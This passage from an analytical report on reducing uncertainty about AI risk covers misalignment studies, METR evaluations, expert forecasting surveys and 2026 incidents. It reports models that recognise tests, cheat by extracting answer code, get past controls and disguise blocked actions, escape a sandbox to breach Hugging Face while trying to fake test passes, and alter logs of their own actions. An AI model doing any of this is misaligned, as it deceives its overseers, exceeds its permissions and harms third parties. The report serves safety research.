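Researchers still dispute the cause. Domingues and colleagues, writing in November 2026, say that each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training, so nobody has tested them all under the same conditions. Measurement has also been weak. Most studies used at most about fifty questions, and the reported rate of misalignment depends on which AI model grades the answers and which score counts as misaligned. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend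 harmful things. Domingues and colleagues therefore used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of misconduct instead of a single overall rate.

These studies show that laboratory experiments can reduce structural uncertainty within a year or two of someone noticing a fault. Developers released several new generations of models in that time. The studies provide little evidence of how many other faults remain unnoticed.

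### When a better score may mean concealment

Training against a fault can remove it or hide it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies for emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained a particular trigger. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also pass the tests and misbehave elsewhere, even without such a trigger.

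METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and saw signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. The model often reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

METR nevertheless found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch such overt misconduct, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

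Under the formula from the duck programme, a clean test result shifts confidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test 98 per cent of the time, and a model that hides its misconduct during tests also passes 98 per cent of the time. Even a thousand passes would then leave the developer's confidence unchanged. To learn more, the developer needs evidence that is harder for the hiding model to control.

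METR credits OpenAI with two practices that may supply some reliable evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI monitors its models in ordinary use inside the company, where they have less reason to suspect a test. It also avoids training models on the content of their written reasoning, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to stop writing them down. Outsiders cannot easily check how well these practices work. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot confirm that a model has not simply become better at evading the monitors, because confirming that requires deep access to the company's systems.

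### A measuring instrument at its limit

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each by how long skilled people need to complete it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more.

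GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
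| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles about every four months, as recent estimates suggest, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

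Other analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any individual time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

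AI agents have had lower measured success rates in real work than in laboratory tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On METR's most cautious scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed about half of 11-hour tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures are compatible, but a manager who used one to predict the other would be badly wrong. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, although OpenAI's own figure doubled in seven months.

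METR has continued to revise the instrument. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR's newest assessment of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that the models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at judgement than at coding. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This limits what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' results. AI agents can quickly improve a model's score on an existing test, but people still have to devise the tests.

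Evaluators can still reach a decision when a figure is unreliable. METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. This approach is reasonable for a model that follows the trend, but it would work badly for a model that departs from the trend, when a warning would be most valuable.

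### A trial with people

Studying what people can do with AI takes longer than studying the models alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

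Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a very large benefit is unlikely, but AI may have helped moderately or not at all.

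The trial was well designed but turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, nearly three times the actual rate. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take about 440 people in each group, by a standard approximation, nearly six times as many as the trial had. Researchers would have to recruit, pay and supervise another 700 people, whereas in an experiment on an AI model they can get a larger sample by copying the model.

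The treatment also changed during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, both released after the trial began. They published the results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because newer systems are better at tasks such as analysing genetic sequences and people are becoming more skilled at using AI.

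A later METR investigation of Anthropic shows how quickly this kind of evidence can go out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. If researchers had begun a trial like Hong and colleagues' with the July model and taken as long, they would have published the following spring, at least two models later.

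### What researchers cannot copy

Companies can run randomised experiments on their users, for example by giving a new version of a model to one user in ten and comparing the two groups' conversations. This works for effects that stay with the individual, such as whether a student gets a correct explanation, but poorly for effects that spread through society, because there is no second society without the model to compare against. If a new version helps criminals write better fraudulent messages, the victims will include people in both groups and people who use no AI at all. If a firm cuts its prices because of AI, it takes business from rivals that don't use it, so those rivals are no longer an untreated comparison group.

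Restoring a saved checkpoint of an earlier model does not restore the jobs, habits or security that people had before the later one was released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), notes that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other software around it. Even a thorough laboratory test covers only some of the settings in which people will use the model.

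Researchers also cannot test a system more capable than any yet built. They can use two existing models as stand-ins, the weaker for today's system and the stronger for a future one, as Chen and colleagues did with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. But that team could check the outcome because they already had Opus 4.8 and considered it safe enough to run. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the composite index the team used. Like the treated forests that have not yet had a wildfire, the safeguards have not been tested in the event they are meant for.

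### Whether findings carry over to the next model

Nobody can test the next model before it exists, so a developer has to decide how much to rely on findings from the last one. Theorists have long disagreed about this, but there is still little direct evidence.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive releases from four families of models, eight releases in all, by measuring how often attempts to provoke harmful answers succeed. From the earlier releases to the later ones, the success rate rose by 8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and by 10 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models. It fell by 7 per cent for Pixtral and 5 per cent for Qwen. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the riskiest, so the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the success rates.

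The GPT result also depended on the kind of prompt. Attacks that used images became 18 per cent more successful, while text-only attacks became 4 per cent less successful. A developer that had tested only with text would have concluded that the new model was safer.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) examines four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The researchers evolved a collection of attacks against each generation and replayed it against the others. If old attacks still work on a new model, its safety improvements may be superficial. Resistance to attack did not rise steadily from one generation to the next, but the evidence is weak because the researchers ran only three repetitions per model. When two models are compared, their six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every result for one model were higher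 than every result for the other, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1.

Protective measures sometimes transfer between models better than a measured level of safety does. Chen and colleagues found that their training methods still worked on larger models, although they had to train those models afresh. *SafeEvolve* (2026) deals with protections outside the model, namely the instructions and learned skills that guide how it uses tools. The researchers developed these for a four-billion-parameter model and applied them to other models without further training. The protections carried over, but the gains varied. An eight-billion-parameter model became safer on every benchmark but sometimes became less useful under attack.

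Faults can carry over between models too. Emergent misalignment has recurred across model families and sizes, so a developer has good reason to expect it in the next model. Even if the rate differs, the developer can learn what to test for from research on old models.

Forecasts have a mixed record. After evaluating GPT-5, METR predicted that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. The prediction covered only similar models, so when OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked that the new model was similar before relying on the prediction. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR found no risky changes in its design, its training incentives or what it could access. METR judged that the prediction had held.

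A forecast about a different ability failed within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had expected this horizon to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, based on data up to April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the model scored almost perfectly on their tasks. This ability matters for safety because monitors cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down.

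These findings support using old results to choose what to test, and sometimes which remedy to try first. They give much less support for assuming that a new model is as safe as the last. Most of the findings also concern behavior that researchers can provoke in a short conversation, so they provide little evidence about a system that behaves well until it has a worthwhile opportunity to misbehave.

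### What this means for each kind of decision

For most deployment changes, developers have ample room to experiment and can reduce much of the uncertainty. They can give the new version to a random share of users, keep the rest on the old one, and repeat the comparison the following week. A narrow update can change a model's behavior elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment, so developers have reason to test more than the feature that changed. Slow effects on users and society remain hard to detect, and a developer may replace the model before anyone has measured them.

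Before releasing a model's weights, the developer has the same freedom to experiment. It can fine-tune copies in the ways outsiders might, including on insecure code or bad advice. But outsiders can choose from an unlimited range of training data, and they can keep combining the model with better tools for years. In the biology trial, for example, a finding that beginners gained little from the models of mid-2025 would not show what they could do with the same weights and the laboratory software of 2028. Experiments can therefore reduce uncertainty about the model on the day of release much more than uncertainty about its later uses.

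For a capability step, the case for learning from experiments depends on the size of the step. If the new system closely resembles its predecessor, a developer can make a limited prediction, as METR did after GPT-5, and check it early. A larger step goes beyond the range of the experiments and perhaps of the measuring instruments. In the worked example, a developer facing the larger possible loss had to catch more than 99 in 100 unsafe systems. None of these experiments estimates the share of unsafe systems a developer would catch among systems that nobody has built yet, and the most successful experiments dealt with faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

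## Expert surveys on whether the uncertainty is shrinking

Laboratory results can reduce uncertainty about a particular fault in a particular model, but it is harder to tell whether they reduce uncertainty about AI risk as a whole, because nobody can measure that risk directly. One indirect check is to ask informed people for probabilities and see whether evidence changes their answers soon enough to affect decisions. The answers bear on three easily confused questions: whether forecasts of capability are getting better, whether estimates of catastrophic risk are converging, and whether agreement would change any decision.

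### Pairing sceptics with worried experts

In 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament also included superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Their median estimate was 0.38 per cent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

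Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a follow-up that tested this suspicion. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with knowledge of AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

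By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly moved. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, not because of the debate.

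The groups agreed on more than these numbers show. Both were about 90 per cent confident that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and evidence from the next few years can only partly settle it.

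### How far an answer would move them

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions. They turned the best into 33 questions that took each forecaster about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour each. All but one of these were due to resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

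Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, but their measure differs from the one in decision theory. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ the event in the question, the score is

$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(q,p) = q\log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

$D$ is zero when the answer leaves an estimate unchanged, and it grows as the estimate moves. In their example, Alice gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 per cent if AI showed this ability and fall to 15.7 per cent if it did not. The question of whether AI will show this ability scores 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would occur would score 0.217, so the question gives her about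 2 per cent of the information she could get.

This score measures how far a belief would move, even if the move would not change any decision.

For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Some popular topics, including whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment, were uninformative to the median person in either group.

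### The best question they found

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues used to represent the two groups, the forecasts were:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
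|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two outcomes by their probability and expected the answer to close 5.35 per cent of the gap, which they convert to 1.22 points. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure; plain subtraction gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. By either method, roughly 95 per cent of the disagreement would remain. The gap would shrink only if evaluators did not find the abilities, because the concerned participant would then become slightly less worried. If evaluators did find the abilities, this pair would disagree more than before.

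This does not show that evidence cannot change forecasters' minds. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of what she expects to believe later, so someone at 0.1 per cent can't think she has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending up above 1 per cent. She must therefore expect her estimate to change little, even if a surprise would change it a lot. The median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 per cent if evaluators found the abilities, but thought this only 1 per cent likely. The researchers also did not ask how people would react to several surprises together.

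People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question described two AI disasters, the second larger. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe given these disasters at 37 per cent. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Some participants reasoned, plausibly, that early disasters would prompt a stronger response, but a developer could not safely base a plan on either number.

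### Waiting for 2030

Most of these questions could resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. The expected convergence on the METR question depends on a "no", so most of it would come seven years after the study, when developers will have replaced their models many times.

There is already evidence on some of the questions. One asked whether AI would solve any of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, but the question requires a panel to credit AI with the key parts of a solution. Even a clear "yes" would change the dispute little. The concerned group's median would be 20 per cent after a "yes" and 23.75 per cent after a "no", while the sceptics' would be 0.12 per cent after a "yes" and 0.10 per cent after a "no".

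Another question was whether AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 language models had overtaken the general public but still forecast less accurately than superforecasters. The models had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

An outside observer could learn more from the answers than the participants expect to. Suppose a manager gives the two groups' views equal weight and updates as the duck managers did. The median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities, and the median sceptic gave 1 per cent. Finding them would raise the weight on the concerned view from 50 to 96 per cent, while not finding them would lower it to 43 per cent. But this only tests the groups' forecasts for 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues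 leave open how much to trust a group's views about 2100 if it was right about 2030. A developer faces much the same problem when it uses weak models to predict strong ones.

### Capability forecasts that events overtook

Forecasts of capability are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since June 2025. From 20 November to 20 December 2025, it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of problems.

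According to a comment beneath the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about one time in twenty, so luck may explain part of the result. Luck is less likely to explain the broader pattern of underestimating progress, because the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters did so on three other benchmarks. The institute also reported in July 2025 that AI had crossed a biosecurity threshold that most of its experts had not expected it to cross before 2030.

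The same thing nearly happened while a later survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents predicted how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. The best figure at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

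The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for reaching eight hours. For 2026, they predicted growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. If that growth rate continued, it would lead to eight hours by autumn 2027, so they evidently expected progress to slow. It may, but they have recently underestimated progress.

These results do not show that capability forecasts are improving, which would require comparing errors on similar questions over several years. A manager who knows that experts tend to guess low can still plan for faster progress than they predict, but this correction works only while the bias lasts. It also does not show whether a higher benchmark score makes a model more dangerous.

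The panel has raised its estimate of AI's overall importance. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. This convergence is about how much AI will matter, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Someone could expect AI to be as important as agriculture and still think extinction very unlikely.

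### Who answers, and what they are asked

Survey results depend on who takes part. Rosenberg and colleagues chose two groups that disagreed with each other, so the gap between them does not show how much AI experts in general disagree. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days in one long-running project, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

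The effort experts put into surveys also varies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts on the institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In that time, an expert can make a considered guess but can hardly investigate a disputed technical claim.

For some questions, experts predict a future panel's judgement. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If so, the median expected date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25 per cent chance of a date after 2065. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its account of an earlier survey after critics noticed a related confusion between what respondents believed and what they thought the panel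 would say.

People can also agree on a forecast for different reasons. In the late 2025 survey, people who made similar forecasts about data centres and company valuations disagreed about the cause. Some saw a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. Those two views call for different responses and imply different outcomes in a recession.

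People can also converge on an error. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecast for METR's measure, and within days both forecasts looked too low. Similarly, all four duck models over-predicted the population. The risk may be greater when each group looks mainly to its own members for guidance. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable as long as someone in the group has examined that evidence independently.

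### Choosing well without agreement

Managers can learn without consensus. After twelve years of counts, managers in the duck programme were still unsure whether hunting mortality was additive, but they were able to set a hunting season. Disagreement matters when it would lead people to choose different actions. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity is 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both are far too high.

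The worked example of a developer with a possibly unsafe system shows when this holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each group's final estimate were the probability that this one system is unsafe. As before, $L$ is the loss from fully using an unsafe system, and $P$ is the chance that the trial fails to catch the problem in time.

| Loss, $L$ | Best choice at 0.12% (sceptics) | Best choice at 20% (concerned) |
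|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Full use without a trial | Trial if $P$ is below 18% |
| 100,000 | Trial if $P$ is below 79% | Trial if $P$ is below 0.37% |
| 10,000,000 | Trial if $P$ is below 0.79% | Trial if $P$ is below 0.004% |

When $L$ is 100,000, neither group would use the system without a trial, and both would accept a trial that missed only one unsafe system in a thousand. Better trials could therefore lead both groups to the same decision even if they still disagreed. If the trial missed one in twenty, the sceptics would go ahead and the concerned group would hold back, so the decision would depend on which group's view was adopted.

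Sceptics and concerned participants may disagree about whether trying a step up in AI capability is safe, but they could still agree beforehand on what finding would make them stop. All but one of the sceptics accepted that models able to replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown would probably be dangerous. A sceptic who sees only a 1 per cent chance of finding such a model gives up very little by promising to stop if one is found, and a concerned participant gains a good deal from that promise. The agreement works only if evaluators can detect those abilities before a model uses them.

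## Incidents, rollbacks and recalls

Several times in 2026, AI developers discovered that their models had a capability only after the models had used it, sometimes on other people's computers. These incidents and two milder ones from 2025 are the best evidence so far on whether frontier AI meets the conditions of controllability and reversibility. The most useful facts about each case are how long the developer took to notice the harm, what it stopped, and what it could not undo.

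### Withdrawing GPT-4o, twice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published a review of the episode on 2 May. The new version had done well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some testers who tried the model by hand thought its manner was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it released the update. The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. Otherwise the case resembles setting a duck season, because the possible harm was mostly limited, similar decisions would soon follow, and one organisation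 could reverse the change for everyone at once.

OpenAI found GPT-4o much harder to remove that August. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had grown attached to it. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

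Both changes were technically easy. In April users lost a version that was a few days old and got back one they knew, but in August they lost a model they had been using for up to 15 months. A deployment change therefore becomes harder to reverse as people come to rely on it. This matters most for harms that develop slowly. If a developer took a year to establish that a model made some users emotionally dependent, those users would probably object most to losing it.

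Developers have strong control over deployment changes and can reverse them quickly if they notice the fault within days or weeks. If they reverse a change later, they can reduce the social disruption by giving notice and withdrawing the model in stages, but only if the harm is mild enough to tolerate in the meantime.

### Pausing a long-running model

In spring 2026, OpenAI had an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began to use the model, it often looked for a way around restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually stopped when they met one.

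In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. Its instructions were to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules and submitted them publicly, after spending about an hour finding a way past the controls that should have prevented this. In another task, it tried to recover other entrants' private solutions, and when a scanner blocked the attempt, it disguised what it was doing.

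OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. Its response followed the adaptive cycle fairly closely:

| Step in the cycle | What OpenAI did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set an objective | Sought long, useful work without unauthorised actions | A formula for trading one against the other |
| Act | Allowed limited, monitored use inside the company | |
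| Predict | Relied on existing tests to judge that this use was safe enough | Rival hypotheses with stated probabilities |
| Monitor | Observed failures that the tests had not covered | A published count or rate |
| Revise beliefs | Found that the model remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that checks on single actions missed harmful sequences | Explanations written down before the failures |
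| Adjust | Paused use, built tests from the failures, retrained the model and monitored whole sequences of actions | Separate trials of each change |
| Act again | Restored limited use and kept tuning the monitor | |

The revision also included some double-loop learning, because OpenAI changed what it monitored as well as the model. The explanation that the model forgot instructions was a proper causal hypothesis, and OpenAI reports that training the model to remember them kept it aligned through longer runs.

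OpenAI made several changes at once, so a later improvement does not show which change caused it. The same problem arose on the Columbia River. To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the model did not always behave in the replays as it had originally. Two of the three examples of missed misconduct involved failed attempts. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on one machine, but the command timed out. Classifying such cases by their results makes an attempt that failed by luck look minor.

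OpenAI could not take back the public submission either. It closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries during another company's evaluation. The leak helped the contest, but a dangerous method would have been just as hard to withdraw.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

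### The Hugging Face breach

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the breach arose from tests of how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models escaped the isolated test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

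METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack.

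OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
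| 4–5 July | A shared service failed, and responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level | Staff took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

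Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes this to missed warnings and a failure to act on them. The difference matters for adaptive management. On 27 June the monitoring worked and responders knew roughly what was happening, but the evaluation continued. In the worked example above, this failure counts towards $g$, the probability that an institution ignores an accurate signal. The attack also illustrates $e$, the probability that a trial causes the harm it was meant to help prevent.

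The July repairs failed for another reason. Staff closed the routes they had found but did not change the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and agents regained internet access by a different route on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI measured that tendency only later, in records from a training run that contributed to the main model, using a monitor it had improved with what it learned from the incident. The training had rewarded probing of forbidden systems, which became more common as the run went on. A fault missed in one training run can therefore carry over into the next model's behaviour, which makes it more serious than a missed observation in a duck survey.

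### How much OpenAI could stop and undo

The agents moved much faster than the people responsible for them. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The intrusion began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were involved. The agents had first gained unauthorised internet access by the same general route in May, 55 days before OpenAI recognised their role in the intrusion.

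By then the attack on Hugging Face had ended, though not because OpenAI had decided to intervene. Activity fell sharply on 12 and 13 July as many agents' runs stopped, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many stopped then.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it had considerable control over its models. It disabled the evaluation on 20 July, shut down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It found and shut down one more saved version on 29 July. But shutting down a model does not remove what its agents have left elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services.

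OpenAI and Hugging Face could rebuild machines and replace passwords, but they could not undo the copying of four private code repositories and some private test data. Agents had also placed some of the private data in public repositories. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that the attackers had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that the company found no unauthorised release and no effect on its public artefacts. The damage could have been much worse, since many developers download software and models from the site.

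The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts. They found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions and had succeeded in parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. All the alterations they saw were small, but they raise the same problem as the Viking lander, that a fault can prevent its own correction.

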